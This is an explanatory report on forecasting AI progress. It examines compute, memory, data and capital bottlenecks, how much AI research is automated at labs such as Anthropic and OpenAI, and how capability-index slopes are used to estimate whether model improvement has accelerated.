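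The shortage would then take longer to ease than the packaging shortage did, since a new chip plant usually takes several years to build and equip. The plants also need lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. An early sign of a shortage would be phone makers losing production slots or paying much more for them. Better chip designs can get more computing out of each silicon wafer, but one source of past gains, calculating with less precise numbers, is nearly exhausted because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

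### High-bandwidth memory

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a specialised kind of fast memory, to supply them with data. In 2025 it replaced packaging as the main bottleneck. All three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, were effectively sold out when Epoch AI reviewed the market in May 2026, and the shortage looked set to continue through 2027. An executive at Micron called it the worst mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry.

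The clearest sign of the memory shortage is that some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. Epoch AI also found that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, but part of that increase is because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200.

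Even so, the total bandwidth of the memory shipped in AI chips has been growing more than fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Limited memory supply could still be slowing the growth of computing power. The forecast needs an estimate of how much faster computing power would have grown if buyers could have had all the memory they wanted, but none has been published.

Memory makers can convert production lines that now serve phones, cars and game consoles, though this raises the prices of those products. AI developers can also design models that need far less memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of an efficient open model. If large collectives of AI agents are a route to ASI, the supply of memory will help determine how large they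 can be.

### Data

Data differs from the other supplies because companies can't build factories to produce more human writing. Longterm Wiki lists an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text, and that developers will use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. On that estimate, the shortage could already be starting.

Developers have several substitutes. They can have AI write training text, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. One early distilled model kept 97% of the stronger model's abilities while using 3% of the computing. But distillation requires a stronger model, so it helps developers who are behind more than those in the lead. Genewein and colleagues think developers of frontier models may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly by using data from the models' own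 interactions, in simulations or the real world. OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks.

New environments of this kind probably take months to make, while chip plants take years, but it is hard to make sure the environments are good. A program can check a mathematical proof automatically, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Data would therefore run short in some kinds of work well before others. Signs of a shortage would be rising spending on data for each step of improvement, and larger training runs that bring less benefit than earlier ones did. Since most estimates of algorithmic efficiency include improvements in data, a shortage would also appear in DeepMind's calculation as slower growth in efficiency, even if researchers were inventing better algorithms just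 as fast.

### Capital and revenue

Most of the money for AI infrastructure comes through Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and the cash their businesses generate by 23%. If those trends continued, their spending would exceed the cash they generate around the third quarter of 2026, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash*. At Amazon, the cash left over after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026).

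The companies can continue by borrowing or selling shares, and Alphabet recently raised $85 billion this way. But the build-out then depends on whether investors expect large profits later, and those expectations can change in much less time than it takes to build a data centre.

Observers disagree about how close this limit is. A gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion up front by Epoch AI's estimate, and as much as $50 billion according to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Information reports a projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost almost $7 trillion, and describes capital as the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concludes that capital is not the primary bottleneck in the near term. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch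 AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan.

The terms of that debt are a useful indicator of lenders' confidence in the laboratories' future revenue. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps make them, guaranteed most of the loans behind $30 billion of this. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion they lent without a guarantee. The difference of 2.75 percentage points reflects both the guarantee and the fact that the guaranteed lenders are repaid first. If the difference widened in later deals, or nobody would lend without a guarantee, lenders would be losing confidence. Broadcom profits from selling AI hardware, so a collapse in demand would weaken its guarantee just when lenders needed it.

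Revenue shows whether customers value AI enough to pay for the next round of construction. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from a yearly rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It also notes some signs of slowing, since the total nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. These totals are approximate, partly because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own share.

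Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026 gives firmer numbers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with about 144% from the first to the second. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its computing bill is growing about fourfold a year. At those rates, revenue would still grow faster than the bill, but by a much smaller margin than in the second quarter.

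According to Fortune, the same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. As an illustration, payments spread evenly over seven years would come to about $128 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing, which was nearly 60% of its $17 billion in revenue. To keep to that share, it would need revenue of around $217 billion a year, a little over three times the third-quarter rate. Four more quarters of 47% growth would be enough to reach that level. If growth fell to 50% a year, it would take almost three years.

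Several consecutive quarters in which a laboratory's computing bill grew faster than its revenue would be evidence that revenue no longer supports the build-out. So would laboratories postponing or renegotiating their commitments, or lenders asking for higher interest or more guarantees. A single weak quarter would not be enough, because a laboratory that runs out of chips cannot serve more customers even if demand is strong. Todd predicted that a shortage of chips would keep Anthropic's extraordinary growth in early 2026 from lasting. The third-quarter results fit that explanation. Fortune reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

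Even if revenue keeps growing, present rates of expansion can't continue for long without a much larger economy. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of total computing power, growing their own fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double annually. If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and chips improve 1.5-fold a year, spending would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029. The economy could support that only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. If spending stayed flat, computing power would still grow, because companies would keep adding better chips to those they already own. How much AI progress would slow depends on how far better algorithms can make up for slower growth in computing power.

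### Announced capacity, prices and the share for research

Headlines about AI infrastructure often describe chips that nobody will switch on for years. Lenders are paying out the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's TPU systems in about 16 stages, and expect to have paid only around $24 billion by summer 2027. Capital spending doesn't all add immediate capacity either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some on maintaining existing systems. To estimate what laboratories can use this year, forecasters should start from chips already delivered and subtract those still awaiting installation.

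Prices can reveal a shortage before quantities do. The cost of renting AI chips used to fall by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. The supply of new chips was still growing rapidly then, but demand was growing faster. Prices can rise because AI has become more useful or because production has run into difficulty. If prices rise while supply keeps growing at its usual rate, strong demand is the likelier explanation. If supply growth slows as prices rise, a shortage of some input is probably limiting production. Falling prices together with slower supply growth would suggest that customers or investors are losing interest.

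Laboratories can also ration computing power without raising prices. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes usage limits for subscribers and a switch to smaller default models. A forecaster who tracked only subscription prices would miss such rationing.

Total computing power is also a poor measure of how much computing goes to research. A laboratory divides its chips among serving customers, training new models and testing research ideas. The computing used to test ideas, called experiment compute, may matter most for how quickly algorithms improve. Suppose a laboratory's total grows fourfold in a year while the share serving customers rises from 50% to 70%. Computing for everything else then grows only 2.4-fold. If customers were willing to wait, or if serving them took less computing, the same total could support much more research.

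AI agents are taking less computing power to run. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A laboratory could use the computing power it saves for experiments, or to run more agents for its customers or its own researchers. Outsiders can seldom tell which it does. Epoch AI found enough data to break down spending at only three companies (Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai), and its figures for Anthropic rely on press reports of the company's own projections.

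## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

AI research needs chips, but it also needs people to choose ideas, write code, supervise experiments and interpret the results. If AI takes over this work, a laboratory's research effort no longer depends on how many good researchers it can hire. The automation share measures how far AI has taken over this work. Calculating it requires listing the tasks that make up AI research and then judging how independently AI does each one.

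### The automation levels

Economists often track automation with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for measuring the automation of AI research. One task for computer research scientists is to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks at frontier AI companies, in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The researchers rate each task from 0 to 5 by how much they think current AI automates it. Anthropic has adopted the scale and labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

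| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of it and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and fit the pieces together |
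| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Suppose an engineer's training run keeps crashing. At AL2, the engineer might paste an error message into a chatbot and get a useful explanation. At AL3, AI would write and test a fix that the engineer had outlined. At AL4, the engineer would ask for a stable run, and AI would find the cause, repair it and present the result for approval. At AL5, AI would notice the crash and fix it, possibly without the engineer ever knowing.

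The steps between levels differ in size, so an average level across all tasks would mean little. Going from AL1 to AL2 saves some effort, while going from AL4 to AL5 removes the human almost entirely. It makes more sense to report the share of work that has reached a given level.

Epoch AI's researchers call their ratings quite subjective. They also note that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of what humans do now would leave out.

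### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published an index based on this scale in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific categories. Claude, its own model, then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model acted as judge and assigned the levels.

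In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level (AL3) or above, and none was fully autonomous. So between 64% and 74% was at AL3, where AI does large chunks of the work but people still direct it closely.

The apparently enormous rise since February could come from steady improvement in the underlying ability, because the share of work above a threshold can jump when many tasks cross it at about the same time. Suppose AI could handle 70% of the steps in a typical task in February and 85% in August, and the judge required 80% for AL4. Many tasks would then have crossed the threshold within six months. With so much work at AL3, another steady improvement could produce another jump. The figure in a headline such as Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its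 AI R&D work* (2026) depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between collaborating and leading.

The result also depends on which tasks are on the list and how much weight each one gets. A list drawn from July's records may leave out work that AI had already made unnecessary, and include work that exists only because agents need managing. If all 378 specific categories had equal weight, 26% would be about 98 of them, and formatting a chart would count as much as choosing a research direction.

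Claude's role as judge is another weakness. If Claude overestimates its own part in a task, a second Claude may make the same mistake. Upgrading the judge could also change the ratings even if nobody worked differently. Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), says outside verification would require a method that companies share and a check of the judge by third parties or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessors have.

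The index is compatible with an earlier Anthropic staff survey, in which most employees said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Full delegation in that survey meant handing over tasks that need no checking, which is closer to AL5 than to AL4.

### Code, spending and agent hours

Code is easier to count than tasks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits.

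A writer at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guesses that if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would become less than twice as productive, rather than ten times, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. The share of code written by AI doesn't show who decided what to build. It also can't register much further progress, because the current share can rise by at most another 20 percentage points, however much more capable the models become.

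Code per engineer has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, engineers would still be writing 1.6 times as much themselves as their entire output in 2024. Yet one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Either Claude's share is well above 80%, or the 80% and eightfold figures don't count the same code.

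Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what an eightfold increase in output implies about uplift. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work such as design and discussion, and that each piece of code still requires as much of that other work as before. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output. An eightfold increase therefore means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write much more code for each idea. Only speeding up the other work would greatly increase research productivity.

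Some of the extra code is useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned someone to it for four years, so the company's gain was having fewer errors, which could be worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

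Another crude measure is what researchers spend on agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The investor Tunguz notes that the median had been $14 a day in late March, so it rose more than fortyfold in under five months. These amounts are based on the prices outside customers pay, not on what the computing cost OpenAI. Spending is also an input to research, and it can rise because agents have become more useful, but also because researchers have switched to a more expensive model or no longer mind wasting tokens. The twelvefold gap between the 90th percentile and the median shows at least that heavy use was far from universal.

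OpenAI also counts the hours its agents run. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. Fortune (2026) described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for every day that humans work, but an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that agents ran for six times as many hours as employees worked in August. That figure covers interactive agents throughout the company, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers rely on AI twice as much as OpenAI's do.

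The kind of work the agents do is more informative. OpenAI sorted their output by Epoch AI's categories and found growth in all of them between January and August, notably in coding, technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. This may understate how much planning the agents do, because a decision about what to research next may take a paragraph while the resulting code takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which suggests that people still played an important part in longer work.

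OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also compares agent use with the cost of human labour and measures how researchers divide their time. Time use is harder to inflate than token counts. If agents are taking over coding, researchers should spend fewer hours on it.

### Asking staff how much AI helps

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company expects the true increase was somewhat smaller but finds the overall claim plausible.

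Fourfold productivity could mean a labour uplift of four, as if everyone worked four times as fast without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates this from two other readings:

- How many times larger would the company have to be, without AI? A given number here is worth less than the same labour uplift, because ten people seldom finish a project ten times sooner than one.
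- How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI?

The three figures can differ widely. Suppose a researcher used AI last week to finish a set of experiments and three data dashboards, which would have taken four weeks by hand. The uplift on last week's work is four. But if the dashboards were barely worth having, then without AI the researcher would have skipped them and finished the experiments in a week and a half, so the labour uplift is only about 1.5.

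The post's author guesses, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a labour uplift of around 1.55. Anthropic has since explained that its poll asked about projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the dashboards. Cotra's estimate for the company is higher than either figure, at about ten, but very uncertain. Newer models may account for part of the difference, but a range this wide shows that staff impressions alone can settle little. Even an accurately measured labour uplift would not speed up progress by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power.

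To try to resolve the ambiguity, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, between February and April. It asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. This wording works better for the dashboards, but respondents must put a value on their own work, which may be even harder than estimating time.

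### METR's trial of experienced developers

Much of the distrust of such estimates goes back to METR's randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%.

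Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and they thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's staff made a proportionally equal error in March 2026, their estimated fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold. But nobody knows whether people using much better models for different work misjudge their speed by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

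METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, finds that more recent models speed developers up materially, so the earlier slowdown no longer holds. It also finds that the trial method has become unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or held back certain tasks. They expected AI to help a great deal and didn't want to risk having to work without it. The tasks left in the study were therefore the ones where AI helped least, and the raw data probably understated the true gain.

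The other difficulty is that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three with an agent, but a developer can supervise four agents at the same time. Each task takes 50% longer, but in three hours the developer finishes four tasks instead of the one and a half tasks possible by hand. A study that times each task separately would show a slowdown even though output was more than two and a half times as high. METR is now exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

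METR applied the trial's lesson about self-reports in May 2026, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review concerns a different survey from the poll of 130. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The survey was one of Anthropic's main reasons for concluding that the model could not automate AI research.

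METR criticised the coarse answer options as well as the small sample. The lowest option was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 45% chance had to give the same answer. The framing may also have encouraged low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey would help decide whether to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities Anthropic did not expect to see.

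Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, and METR thought this selective follow-up could bias the result towards low risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, and according to METR, Anthropic counted the missing response as negative. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

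The two surveys were prone to opposite errors. Staff who enjoy working with AI may overstate their productivity, while a survey designed to rule out a danger may lead staff to understate what the model can do. METR recommended larger samples, neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. Asking the same question in the same words every few months would be better still, because a constant bias would distort the level but not the trend.

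### Delegating tasks and speeding up research

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating a process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Agents might write code, run tests and draft results while a researcher decides at each stage whether the work is good enough to continue. AI then does most of the tasks, but the process moves no faster than the researcher can make those decisions. Even if a laboratory automated those decisions too, progress could still be slow because a training run takes weeks or because the AI pursues bad ideas.

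Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, make a related case about software engineering, the profession where they consider AI capabilities furthest along. Evidence from inside AI labs supports part of the objection. Wilmers and colleagues find that human attention has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use, because the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

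A rising automation share can still make some slow scenarios much less likely. In one, AI makes mistakes so often that people have to direct every step, so it only helps with small pieces of work and the share it leads stays close to zero. If Anthropic's judge is even roughly right, the rise in that share to 26% contradicts this scenario.

In another slow scenario, AI leads more and more tasks, but people spend all the time they save on checking its work. The share of tasks led by AI would rise in that scenario too, so ruling it out takes evidence about output. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as those employees adopted new AI tools. But they measured code, sales and contracts, which don't directly measure research progress. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the company's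 computing power had also grown.

Anthropic answers the objection by noting that most AI progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at much of this. Even if people still chose every research direction, each of them could direct far more work than before. This argument is persuasive as long as there is enough computing power to run the additional experiments and enough good ideas to test. If either runs short, the additional work will bring less benefit.

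Narayanan is right about what one can infer from delegation or automation alone, but whether research has sped up has to be measured separately. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence of a speedup. This makes it harder to argue that delegation has achieved nothing, though it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research.

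### What a higher reading would mean

If the index rose from 26% to 60%, most of the additional 34 percentage points would have to come from AL3, so AI would have taken the lead in about half of the work that people now direct closely. This would be strong evidence against the idea that AI is stuck at collaboration. The human time saved would depend on how long supervision takes. The table assumes that the percentages refer to working time and that tasks AI does not lead take as long as they would without AI.

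| Share of work AI leads | Output per person if supervision takes no time | Output per person if supervision takes a quarter of the original time |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 60% | 2.5x | 1.8x |
| 90% | 10x | 3.1x |
| 100% | No limit from human time | 4x |

Going from 26% to 60% would raise output per person by 46% if supervision took a quarter of the original time, and by 85% if it took none. Both increases are much smaller than the 130% rise in the index itself. It also matters to forecasters which tasks AI took over. If the rise came only from building and running experiments, people would still decide what to work on, and they might soon have more results than they could use.

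The first column follows Amdahl's law, so the last few percent of the work may matter most, because the tenfold limit remains until the final tenth is automated. In the second column, supervision sets the limit at 100%, and output per person can't rise more than fourfold until tasks move from AL4 to AL5. An index that counts only the share at AL4 or above would miss that move, so the AL5 share, now zero, needs to be tracked separately.

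Choosing which problems matter and when to give up on an approach will probably be among the last research tasks that AI takes over, but there are early signs of progress on these too. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had led a session off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that newer models are better than older ones at choosing the next step, though it doesn't show that AI has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

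Anthropic also had agents work on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

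Research could speed up greatly before AI can do these last tasks. METR points out that progress could become massively faster if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the overall direction. The index might also never reach 100%, because some tasks might become unnecessary without ever being automated. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the main findings, which AI systems doing research might not need if they had other ways of communicating with one another. A forecaster would have to check whether research still depended on the last few percent of tasks before treating them as a bottleneck.

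## Measuring whether progress has sped up

If AI is speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to show this, so forecasters use capability indexes and check whether the trend line through the best models' scores has become steeper.

### How a capability index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the statistical model set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. The expected score of AI model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

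$$p_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of all three that come closest to reproducing every known score. The index can compare two models with no benchmark in common, provided that other models link their tests.

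Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an $\alpha$ of 0.1.

| Capability | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Each ten-point gain on the index multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.7. Starting from a benchmark score of 50%, that adds 23 percentage points, but going from 170 to 180 on the index adds only three. The benchmark therefore gives little information about models above 170, and the index needs harder benchmarks to tell them apart.

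An index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but neither affects the acceleration factor, which is a ratio of two slopes. Interpreting the factor, however, requires assuming that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Above the level of the older tests, the size of a point depends on a few hard benchmarks and on which models have been tested on them. If the same improvement earned 30% more points there than lower on the scale, steady progress would appear as a 1.3x acceleration.

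Equal steps on the index also may not be equally useful or hard to achieve. A ten-point gain might make a chatbot slightly more accurate at one level and make an agent reliable enough to work unattended at another. A steeper line means that models are gaining index points faster, but it does not necessarily mean that their practical value is growing faster.

### Estimating a change of slope

Analysts usually take the models that set a new record when they appeared and fit a line that may bend at some date $\tau$:

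$$C(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\, t - \tau).$$

Before $\tau$ capability grows by $b$ points a year, and afterwards by $b + c$. The acceleration factor is $(b + c)/b$.

This equation has no term for a one-time jump, so a jump will make the fitted slope steeper. Suppose progress is a steady 15 points a year, except that one model adds a jump of 6 points. The table compares the total gain since just before that model with the gain from the usual rate alone.

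| Months since the jump | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent speed-up | 3.4x | 1.8x | 1.4x | 1.2x |

The apparent speed-up shrinks over time, whereas a lasting change of slope would keep the same ratio of new slope to old. In the first few months, nobody can tell the two apart using only the index.

### The Mythos Preview jump

This problem arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates the two models' scores from Anthropic's graph at roughly 153 and 161. A gain of eight points used to take about six months.

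Anthropic fitted bending lines to its scores, with different models as the bend.

| Position of the bend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

Moving the start date of the acceleration by one model more than doubles the estimate. The 4.28x figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Analysts who choose the start date after seeing the graph will tend to put it just before the most impressive result, and if they try enough dates, they can find an acceleration in data that follow a straight line with some noise. They can avoid this by fixing the date in advance or testing the new slope on models released later.

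The first such test came nine days after the announcement, with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had drawn a trend line through the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above that line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview therefore looks like a one-time jump, since the next model was close to the old trend. Opus 4.7 probably came too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't rule out that Mythos Preview helped researchers.

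An unusually large model would explain the jump. Leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier above Opus, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had trained it with about $10^{27}$ operations. But that is roughly in line with the long-run industry trend for that date, so it's unclear whether the training run was exceptional for Anthropic. If it was, progress should have slowed again as compute returned to trend.

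Training aimed at the benchmarks can also raise an index more than it raises general ability. Anthropic may have optimised more for its internal tests than for the public ones. The writer Ramez Naam tried converting the scores to Epoch's public scale and found a less impressive jump. However, he used a Claude model for the conversion, and at least one older model's score did not match the published figure.

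Anthropic credited human research. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who confirmed that they had worked without significant help from AI. The company said this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest for it to substantiate publicly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Six more months of models provided clearer evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

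METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Progress on messier work could be slower.

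The main measurement behind this conclusion is the slope of AECI:

| Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

A 1.9x speedup means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The confidence interval reflects noise in the data, assuming that the method of analysis is right. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1x, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x.

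Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would distort the combined trend and 1.9x would be the better estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

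The estimate of 1.9x is close to the 1.86x that Anthropic calculated in April with the bend at Opus 4.5, while the 4.28x estimate has not held up. This is fairly good evidence that a lasting change occurred in late 2025. However, the 1.9x and 1.86x estimates are not independent, because they share their older data.

A one-time jump also probably doesn't explain a 1.9x speedup. If the old rate was 15 points a year, a jump would have to be 13.5 points to look like a 1.9x speedup over a full year, and Mythos Preview was only 5.8 points above trend. A fitted line can exaggerate a jump somewhat, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

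Much of the evidence for a steeper slope comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks one can validly argue from the public models alone that there was one step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The internal models rule that out, and recent additions to them raised the estimated slope from about 1.7x to 1.9x. The estimate rose because more data came in, which doesn't show that the pace itself rose again between the two estimates.

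A mixture of jump and slope is still possible. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with the help of Claude Opus 5.5 and found, in *dprkay's Shortform*, that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. If part of last year's gain was a one-time jump, the pace to project forward is nearer 1.6x than 1.9x.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

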